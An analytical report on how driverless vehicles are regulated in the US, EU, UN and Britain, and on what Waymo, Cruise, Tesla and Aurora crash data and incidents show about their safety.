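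Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that NHTSA has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation. If NHTSA rewrites enough of the old standards, companies like Zoox will no longer need exemptions, and the agency will no longer be able to attach conditions to them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is also working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Morrison expects the first federal standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. If NHTSA drops the old requirements before it sets the new ones, federal officials will for a time review driverless vehicles less than they do now.

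### Two bills in Congress

Congress has considered two bills that would change this division of work. One of them, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require federal safety standards by September 2027. It advanced in the House of Representatives in February 2026 by 12 votes to 11, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*.

The version introduced that month would forbid state laws that "prohibit in whole or in part" the sale or introduction of automated driving systems, as FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) explains. A court might have to decide whether a permit requirement like California's prohibits them "in part". States could not demand crash reports that already go to a new federal database. That database would replace NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill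 a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). Companies could also earn limited revenue during testing, which California forbids.

The second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers trucks that cross state lines. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard. A manufacturer would then certify, through a safety case, that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* points out that this keeps the self-certification model. The manufacturer would have to write down its argument, but it would also certify that the argument succeeds. The bill would leave courts to settle crash liability as they do now.

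Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports a committee vote of 62 to 2 on 22 May 2026, not a vote of the whole House as its title suggests. The truck bill drew far more support than the wider SELF DRIVE Act, which was still pending then. This may be partly because the truck bill is a small part of a $580 billion transport package.

### California's three permits

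California requires a separate permit for each of the three steps from supervised testing to deployment, as Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

The state changed its test for deployment in April 2026. The earlier rules required enough testing to satisfy the DMV that the vehicles "are safe to operate on public roads". California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead requires the department to be satisfied that the ADS does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The new wording makes it clearer that some risk remains, but it leaves the department to decide, case by case, how much is reasonable.

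California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case in much the same terms as the standard UL 4600. The company must include some specific details, such as the average and maximum communication delay between a vehicle and its remote assistant, and describe the tests that show operations can tolerate that delay. But the company submits a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, so the department may not see every claim and piece of evidence unless it asks for more.

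The department may consult outside experts. At $200 an hour, the $3,275 application fee would pay for about 16 hours of an engineer's time, or about two minutes for each of the almost 500 claims in Aurora's safety case for driving without an operator. The department may spend more than the fee brings in, but a thorough review of a case that size would take months of skilled work.

California also relies on the company's own statements about safety. The company must certify that, based on its own tests, it is satisfied that the vehicles are safe for deployment, and it signs its reports under penalty of perjury. If it misrepresents safety information, California DMV can suspend the permit immediately. These penalties mainly deter concealment, because a company that wrongly believes its vehicles are safe can still certify them honestly.

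After approval, the company must apply again before it adds a road type, area or vehicle model, changes its operating hours, or removes a weather restriction. The list does not include a new version of the driving software or a larger fleet, though either can raise the risk. A company could therefore rewrite much of its software, or grow from 100 cars to 1,000 in the same district, without amending its permit.

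The state's powers after launch partly make up for this. It can cut the number of cars, the area or the hours, or require the company to put a test driver or support worker back in the vehicle. Suspension normally requires 30 days' written notice, but the department can act at once against an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. It does not have to identify the fault first, so this power is faster to use than a contested federal recall.

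### What a mileage minimum shows

California requires at least 50,000 test miles per phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, but only 10,000 for a vehicle that cannot exceed 25 mph. The miles can include crashes, because the DMV judges the company's reports of them.

The table shows the most each minimum could reveal, assuming every mile was driverless and free of crashes. It applies the RAND study's rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles to every type of vehicle, although trucks and slow shuttles have different rates.

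| Minimum | Upper limit on the crash rate after no crashes, as a multiple of the human rate | Chance that a vehicle crashing ten times as often as people has at least one crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles (low-speed vehicle) | 160 | 17% |
| 25,000 miles (extension of a car permit) | 63 | 38% |
| 50,000 miles (car) | 32 | 61% |
| 500,000 miles (heavy truck) | 3.2 | over 99.9% |

The minimum for cars would reveal a vehicle that crashes a hundred times as often as people do, but it could easily miss one that crashes ten times as often. The first 50,000 miles are even weaker evidence because a safety driver is aboard. If that driver prevents 80% of crashes, the 61% in the table falls to 17%.

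The truck minimum is a much better test of ordinary crashes, but California accepts up to 400,000 of those miles from other states. A company that drove just the remaining 100,000 miles in California without a crash would have shown only that its crash rate there was less than 16 times the human rate.

None of these distances is a serious obstacle. At 25 mph, ten cars driving 40 hours a week would finish 50,000 miles in five weeks, and Waymo's fleet drove that far about every two hours in February 2026. A minimum high enough to test the death rate would amount to a ban, because no small fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles. The requirement that the company drive throughout its operational design domain is more useful than the minimum distance. It gives the company's engineers a chance to find problems on every kind of road they plan to use, and it gives the department records to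 ask about.

### Texas

A 2017 Texas law allowed driverless vehicles without a state permit. Companies had to insure and register the vehicles, fit each with a recording device and ensure that it could comply with traffic law. Cities could not add their own rules. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, now requires state authorisation for commercial driverless service.

To get the authorisation, a company must declare in writing that its vehicles can follow traffic law, comply with federal standards and reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails. It must also give the police and fire services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. It does not have to drive a minimum distance or submit a safety case. The authorisation is mainly a way for state officials to know which companies are operating and to restrict or suspend any whose vehicles endanger the public.

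Companies have responded to the difference. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* observes that California lost considerable ground in driverless trucking to states such as Texas and Arizona, which already had rules for testing and deployment. If a company starts where the rules are lightest, people there are exposed to its first driverless miles. California can count most of those miles towards its truck minimum, so its residents benefit from evidence gathered by putting Texans at risk. Reusing the data is sensible, but it means strict rules in one state can move the earliest risk elsewhere without reducing it.

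### Europe and the United Nations

In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires a national authority, rather than the manufacturer, to approve a type of vehicle with an ADS before anyone registers one. The authority examines the manufacturer's documents and tests, and assesses its safety management system, the procedures the company uses to find and control risks. The 2022 rules covered small series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 of each type a year.

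The manufacturer proposes its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, competent and careful manual driving, and the state of the art. A footnote suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), based on accidents involving cars, buses and trucks in the EU. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that doing so leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

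This hourly limit is unusually concrete for a legal text. At an average of 25 mph, it equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the US rate of 1.09. At 60 mph it equals 0.17, because a vehicle covers more miles in each hour. The limit is therefore more than twice as strict per mile for a motorway truck as for a city robotaxi.

Road tests before launch cannot show that a vehicle meets a limit of one death per 10 million hours of driving. Even with no deaths, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours of driving, or 34 years for 100 cars running day and night. The authority therefore has to rely on simulation, track tests and engineering analysis, so the limit is more useful as a target for designers than as a test that a vehicle passes or fails.

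Vehicle approval also does not settle where the vehicle may operate, because member states keep control over traffic and local transport. In Germany, for example, a driverless service needs separate approval for its operating area.

The UN regulation on automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026, extends much of this approach to other countries. The manufacturer must submit a safety case, pass an audit of its safety management system, and report on the vehicle's performance after launch. The authority checks the manufacturer's claims with tests on tracks and public roads. Under the 1958 treaty that governs these regulations, a new regulation takes effect about six months after countries are notified of it, unless more than a fifth of them object. Authorities therefore cannot expect to grant approvals under this one before early 2027.

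Countries that apply a UN regulation recognise one another's approvals under it. This saves manufacturers from repeating the same tests in dozens of countries, but a careless authority could admit a dangerous vehicle to all of them. The risk is greater for an ADS than for headlights, because judging a safety case takes much more discretion than measuring a beam. The United States does not belong to the underlying treaty, so the regulation does not bind it.

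### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that these vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that British roads are safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

The first aim is stricter than matching average drivers. It resembles the standard that British courts already use for careless driving, which compares a driver's conduct with that of a competent and careful driver. The second aim is a positive risk balance. Parliament avoided choosing between judging conduct in single events and judging total harm, but the principles will have to explain how to measure either before launch.

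The Act makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. If there is no human on board to take charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. These companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information or give false information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This goes further than suspending a permit, since a manager who hides a bad test result could go to prison.

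The government sought evidence in 2025 on what the statement should contain and planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It also planned to allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. Until the statement is in force, companies cannot know what evidence will meet the "careful and competent" standard.

### Approval first or recall afterwards

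Supporters of prior approval point out that a recall usually comes after something has gone wrong. Before launch, the company also knows far more about its vehicle than anyone else. Applying for approval requires the company to write down its reasoning, so someone who does not depend on the launch can look for gaps.

Supporters of self-certification reply that the regulator cannot measure the death rate before launch either. It reviews the same simulation results as the company, often with less expertise, and may delay a vehicle that would save lives. A government permit can also give the public more confidence than the evidence supports. The US aviation regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX before it entered service, but had delegated much of that work to Boeing.

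Whether a review saves lives depends on how long it takes and how many dangerous cars it catches, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company wants to run 100 cars for a total of five million miles a year. There is a 10% chance that the cars are ten times as dangerous as human drivers and a 90% chance that they would never kill anyone. A six-month review would delay the good cars, leading to about 0.025 additional expected deaths. If the dangerous cars would otherwise run for a year before anyone stopped them, launching without a review would lead to about 0.049 additional expected deaths. The six-month review is therefore worthwhile if it catches at least half of the dangerous cars. A two-month review would need to catch only one in six.

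If regulators could spot the dangerous fleet within a month, launching without a review would lead to the loss of only about 0.004 lives, and even a perfect six-month review would do more harm than good. Regulators could detect the danger that early in this example, because a fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers would probably be involved in about three reported injuries a month, compared with one every three months for human drivers. Self-certification is therefore easiest to defend where companies must report crashes promptly and a regulator can stop the fleet at once. The SELF DRIVE Act would allow 30 days for a crash report, which could use up the whole month.

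The example favours recalls in one respect, because it assumes that danger shows up steadily as injuries. A fleet that drives well until the first citywide power cut would give no such warning. Prior review is most likely to help with hazards like this, if reviewers study the design instead of counting miles.

Software updates create a problem for both systems. Requiring approval for every update could make a company wait weeks to correct a fault that is already endangering people. If no updates need approval, vehicles will soon run software the regulator hasn't approved, a problem California mostly accepts. Regulators could instead let companies release urgent corrections immediately but require review of larger changes, though someone would have to decide which changes are large.

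Regulators that require prior approval also need to learn from incidents. California had required permits for years before it adopted its 2026 rules, which the California DMV says require companies to direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA, which had not approved any of these cars' driving, wrote to developers in July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

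For the first driverless launch, the case for outside review is stronger than the case against it. The fleet is small, so a short delay causes few additional deaths, and the regulator has no driverless record from which to detect an unsafe vehicle. The case for review weakens as the fleet grows and its crash record becomes more informative than the company's application. By then the regulator mainly needs prompt data and the power to require a safety driver again.

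## What happened after companies removed the driver

The earlier calculations imply that a driverless fleet much safer than human drivers should be able to show fewer injuries within about ten million miles, but need hundreds of millions to show fewer deaths. They also imply that a good overall crash rate could hide a dangerous behaviour for months. Waymo has now driven far enough to test both predictions.

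### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, written by its own researchers, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo now uses the same method for results on its public website, which cover 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026.

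Waymo's crash data come from the reports that NHTSA requires from every company operating an ADS. For the human benchmark, Waymo uses police records and traffic counts from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. The comparison includes crashes that other people caused and injuries to people outside the Waymo car.

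| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

(The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, so they are slightly too narrow.)

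There are now enough miles to draw conclusions about all three outcomes, though for serious injuries this is recent. At the same benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only about 12 serious-injury crashes over the 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed paper.

The benchmark is a larger source of doubt than chance. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. San Francisco also has a large effect. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix, so the city accounts for over half of the expected crashes but only 30% of the miles. Excluding San Francisco would lower the reduction to 73%, and making both changes would lower it to 60%. Waymo's cars would still have far fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, but Waymo overstates the evidence when it calls the data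 "unequivocal" and claims that at least 841 people avoided injury. Without the reporting correction, that estimate falls to about 510.

Empty cars account for part of the drop in injuries, because a Waymo driving to a pickup has nobody inside to injure. They probably do not account for most of it, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same percentage as injuries.

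About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes caused a serious injury or death, compared with 5.7% in the human benchmark. This is also some evidence against the concern that an ADS might have fewer but deadlier crashes. Waymo does not seem to have shifted risk to people outside the car either. It had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65. These figures do not separate out children or roadworkers.

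Rear-end collisions have fallen least, by 48%, and make up 88 of the 183 injury crashes. The smaller reduction fits the earlier finding that safety drivers could do little to stop other cars from rear-ending theirs.

These totals combine many versions of the software, so they do not show how safe the current version is. They also apply only to the kinds of road Waymo has driven on. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the fleet drives only on pre-mapped urban roads.

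### Too few miles for deaths

Waymo does not publish a comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference. At the US average rate, 271 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths. At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, one in San Francisco in January 2025 and one in Tempe in September 2025. In both cases another driver or rider hit a Waymo from behind, so Waymo's driving was probably not to blame. But a comparison with the human death rate has to count deaths regardless of fault for both Waymo and human drivers.

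Two deaths, when three would be expected at the human rate, are not evidence that the two rates differ. With 95% confidence, they rule out only a death rate more than about twice the human one. Under the exact test described earlier, a fleet with two deaths needs 578 million miles to show it is safer than human drivers. At four million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027, but the result would be valid only if there were no more deaths by then and the company had chosen the test in advance.

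So far, the evidence about deaths is indirect. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results and the 95% fall in serious crashes give good reason to expect fewer deaths, but neither can reveal a rare failure that kills several people at once.

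### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, has compared Waymo with human drivers using liability claims instead of crash reports. People make these claims against whoever they think caused the damage, so the claims reflect responsibility more closely than a count of all crashes. Using claims also avoids having to decide which minor contacts a human driver would have reported.

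The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. It also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, which removes much of the "risk subsidy" described earlier. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that the reductions in this comparison were still 86% and 90%. Modern safety features therefore account for very little of Waymo's advantage.

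The injury result depends on only two claims, where human drivers would have had about 26, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. Injury claims can also take years to settle. The work is not fully independent, because three of the first study's six authors also wrote Waymo's crash-rate papers. In *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026), the insurers' association NAMIC asks for credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before insurers price automated miles differently.

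### What outsiders can check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met or might have met that standard. In driverless operation, Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

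Waymo's few dozen crashes can be compared with the millions that human drivers have, because the precision of the comparison depends mainly on the smaller count. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* disputes this, but human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same 50 million miles. Allowing only for chance, the reduction would be between 60% and 76%.

The results by city are a better reason for caution. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's website gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco, but the two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for where its cars drive in the city. Jacobs also reports, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed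 68% less often than human drivers*, that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* explains that companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and that only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Zoox, for example, had ten crashes that people would probably have reported. That would be more than twice the human rate if Zoox had driven one million miles, but a quarter of it if Zoox had driven ten million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all companies, which doesn't require mileage but cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

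Teoh and colleagues also call their method of reading crash narratives unsustainable as fleets grow. The reports vary in completeness, because companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative as confidential, and between June and September 2025 the federal form omitted the zip code of the crash. Even the IIHS study depends on mileage data from Waymo and the companies' own crash descriptions.

Another complaint is that crash reports miss some problems. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, for example, may do serious harm without touching anything. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

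### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company and Waymo's main rival at the time. The Cruise car braked but hit her before stopping. It then pulled over towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph and injuring her severely.

Cruise hired engineers from the consultancy Exponent, who found that the system had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The system was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact. The engineers concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

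Cruise's crash rate did not predict this. The company had publicised figures showing that, over their first million driverless miles, its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers. Such a count would include the October crash as a single collision that another driver started.

The hazard analysis should have included this problem. Pulling over is one way for a driverless car to reach a minimal risk condition, so engineers should have asked when pulling over might itself hurt someone. It is foreseeable that a pedestrian could be trapped under the car after a collision. A company could test this on a track with a dummy. Simulations that stop at the first impact, like those in Waymo's Phoenix study, would not show it.

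Cruise and its regulators learned of the failure from video of somebody being hurt. California's DMV said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging at their first meeting, which Cruise disputed. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials over poor internet connections and had not told them what it showed. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information.

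Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software to keep them stationary after such a crash. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Engineers could fix the fault within weeks, but the company did not regain trust. A safety case needs evidence that a company will report its failures honestly, because without it regulators cannot rely on the rest of the evidence.

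### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses but then driving on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do.

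Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software could misclassify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car on to clear the road. Two of Waymo's release criteria had come into conflict, and the software wrongly put not impeding progress ahead of obeying traffic rules.

Testing before the release should have caught this. A regression test with a stopped school bus would have to include cases in which the software predicts that the bus is about to move. Waymo's tests either lacked such cases or did not block the release. Waymo's field monitoring found the first known event on 22 September, about a week after the release was widely deployed. Engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December.

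NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a school bus incident in Georgia. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that film cars passing the stop arm, eventually counted at least 19.

None of the 19 illegal passes led to a collision, so they had no effect on Waymo's crash rate. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child, 19 passes would have only about a 2% chance of causing such an injury, and a regulator who tracked only injuries would probably have seen nothing. Koopman and Widen had argued for this reason that regulators should act on individual behaviours.

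Waymo's updates did not fully fix the problem. According to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026), the district reported five incidents in November after the updates and asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) also reports, and later said it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be true, but the restriction would have covered only a few hours a day in a few places. A staged release is supposed to make such temporary limits easy to impose, and this was a good occasion to use one.

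NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

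The weak point in this incident was remote assistance. The seven operators Senator Markey questioned had claimed their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it. A safety case should treat a wrong answer from a remote assistant as an ordinary event and analyze what happens next. For example, the car could have stayed where it was until its own cameras detected the stop arms retracting.

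In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, the behaviour continued for about four months after the company declared it fixed. Nobody has established how many of the later incidents came from the original fault, remote assistants or something else.

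### A school run, a flood and a power cut

A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The girl got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road between two vehicles while the Waymo approached at 17 mph. Waymo says its car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

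Waymo says its model estimates that an attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, so the car would pass a test that compares its reactions with that driver's. But NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, which such a test cannot settle.

In May 2026 Waymo recalled its cars again because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) attributes this to how the system responded to water it had already detected, so better sensors alone would not have helped. Flooding can also put a road outside an ADS's operational design domain within minutes, which is a reason to test how the system recognises the domain's limits.

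On 20 December 2025, San Francisco had a citywide power cut like the one in the earlier hypothetical examples. Waymo's cars could cross junctions with dark traffic lights, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm what their sensors had detected. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service. Unlike in the hypothetical, nobody died. Millions of miles of ordinary driving had not exposed the weakness, but a reviewer could have found it by checking the safety case's assumptions against one another.

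### How four companies removed the driver

Waymo began driving without anyone at the wheel in the Phoenix suburbs in 2017 and opened its driverless service there to the public in October 2020. That month it also published the Phoenix study of its supervised miles and a description of its safety methods. These publications showed outsiders what kinds of crash the safety drivers had prevented but not the targets the cars had to meet, and they came years after the first driverless tests.

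Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. It had announced that its safety case was closed and had published the upper levels of the case, but not the evidence for each claim. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which makes the trucks and was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora said this observer did not drive. Outsiders had no way to confirm how much the observer contributed to safety.

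By early 2026, Aurora had reported 250,000 driverless miles without a collision that its system had caused. At the average rate of reported crashes, a human driver would have a 62% chance of driving that far without any crash. The record is evidence against obvious faults, but it covers far too few miles to compare the trucks with human drivers.

Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without one. Observers reported that Tesla employees followed some of these cars in other vehicles. An employee in a following car may be able to help after a crash but, like a remote assistant, can do little to prevent one.

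Tesla had published no safety case for the service, and the main public evidence was its crash reports. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counts nine crashes over roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one per 55,000 miles, and compares this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because its reports include minor contacts and a collision with an animal. If 22% of the nine crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS study, Tesla would have had two such crashes, or about four per million miles, almost exactly the human rate IIHS used.

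With only two crashes, the true crash rate could be anywhere from a small fraction of the human rate to more than three times that rate. More importantly, a monitor was aboard for all those miles. If the monitors prevented 80% of crashes, the cars alone would have crashed about 20 times per million miles, five times the human rate. Tesla may have had internal evidence that its cars were much safer than this, but the public record did not justify removing the monitors.

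Tesla's Austin robotaxis had been in 14 crashes by early 2026, with two minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Tesla kept the crash narratives confidential until May. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that remote operators were driving in two of the crashes, both with a monitor aboard. One operator drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. These two crashes are evidence about Tesla's remote driving rather than its automated driving, but nobody outside the company could tell which crashes involved remote driving until the narratives were released.

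Tesla has since added the Cybercab, a two-seat car designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Loynds (2026) writes in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that it had eight crashes in its first two months of service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 5 mph, while the two that caused injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard. The total therefore combines driverless service with driver-aboard tests, and calculating a crash rate for either would require the miles driven in each.

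Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, was testing in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026. California's permit process gives the state evidence that Texas does not require, but the public has less information. Nuro has run small delivery vehicles in California with nobody aboard, but at low speeds. That experience is relevant to its engineering and remote operations, but is weak evidence about how often a full-sized robotaxi will crash.
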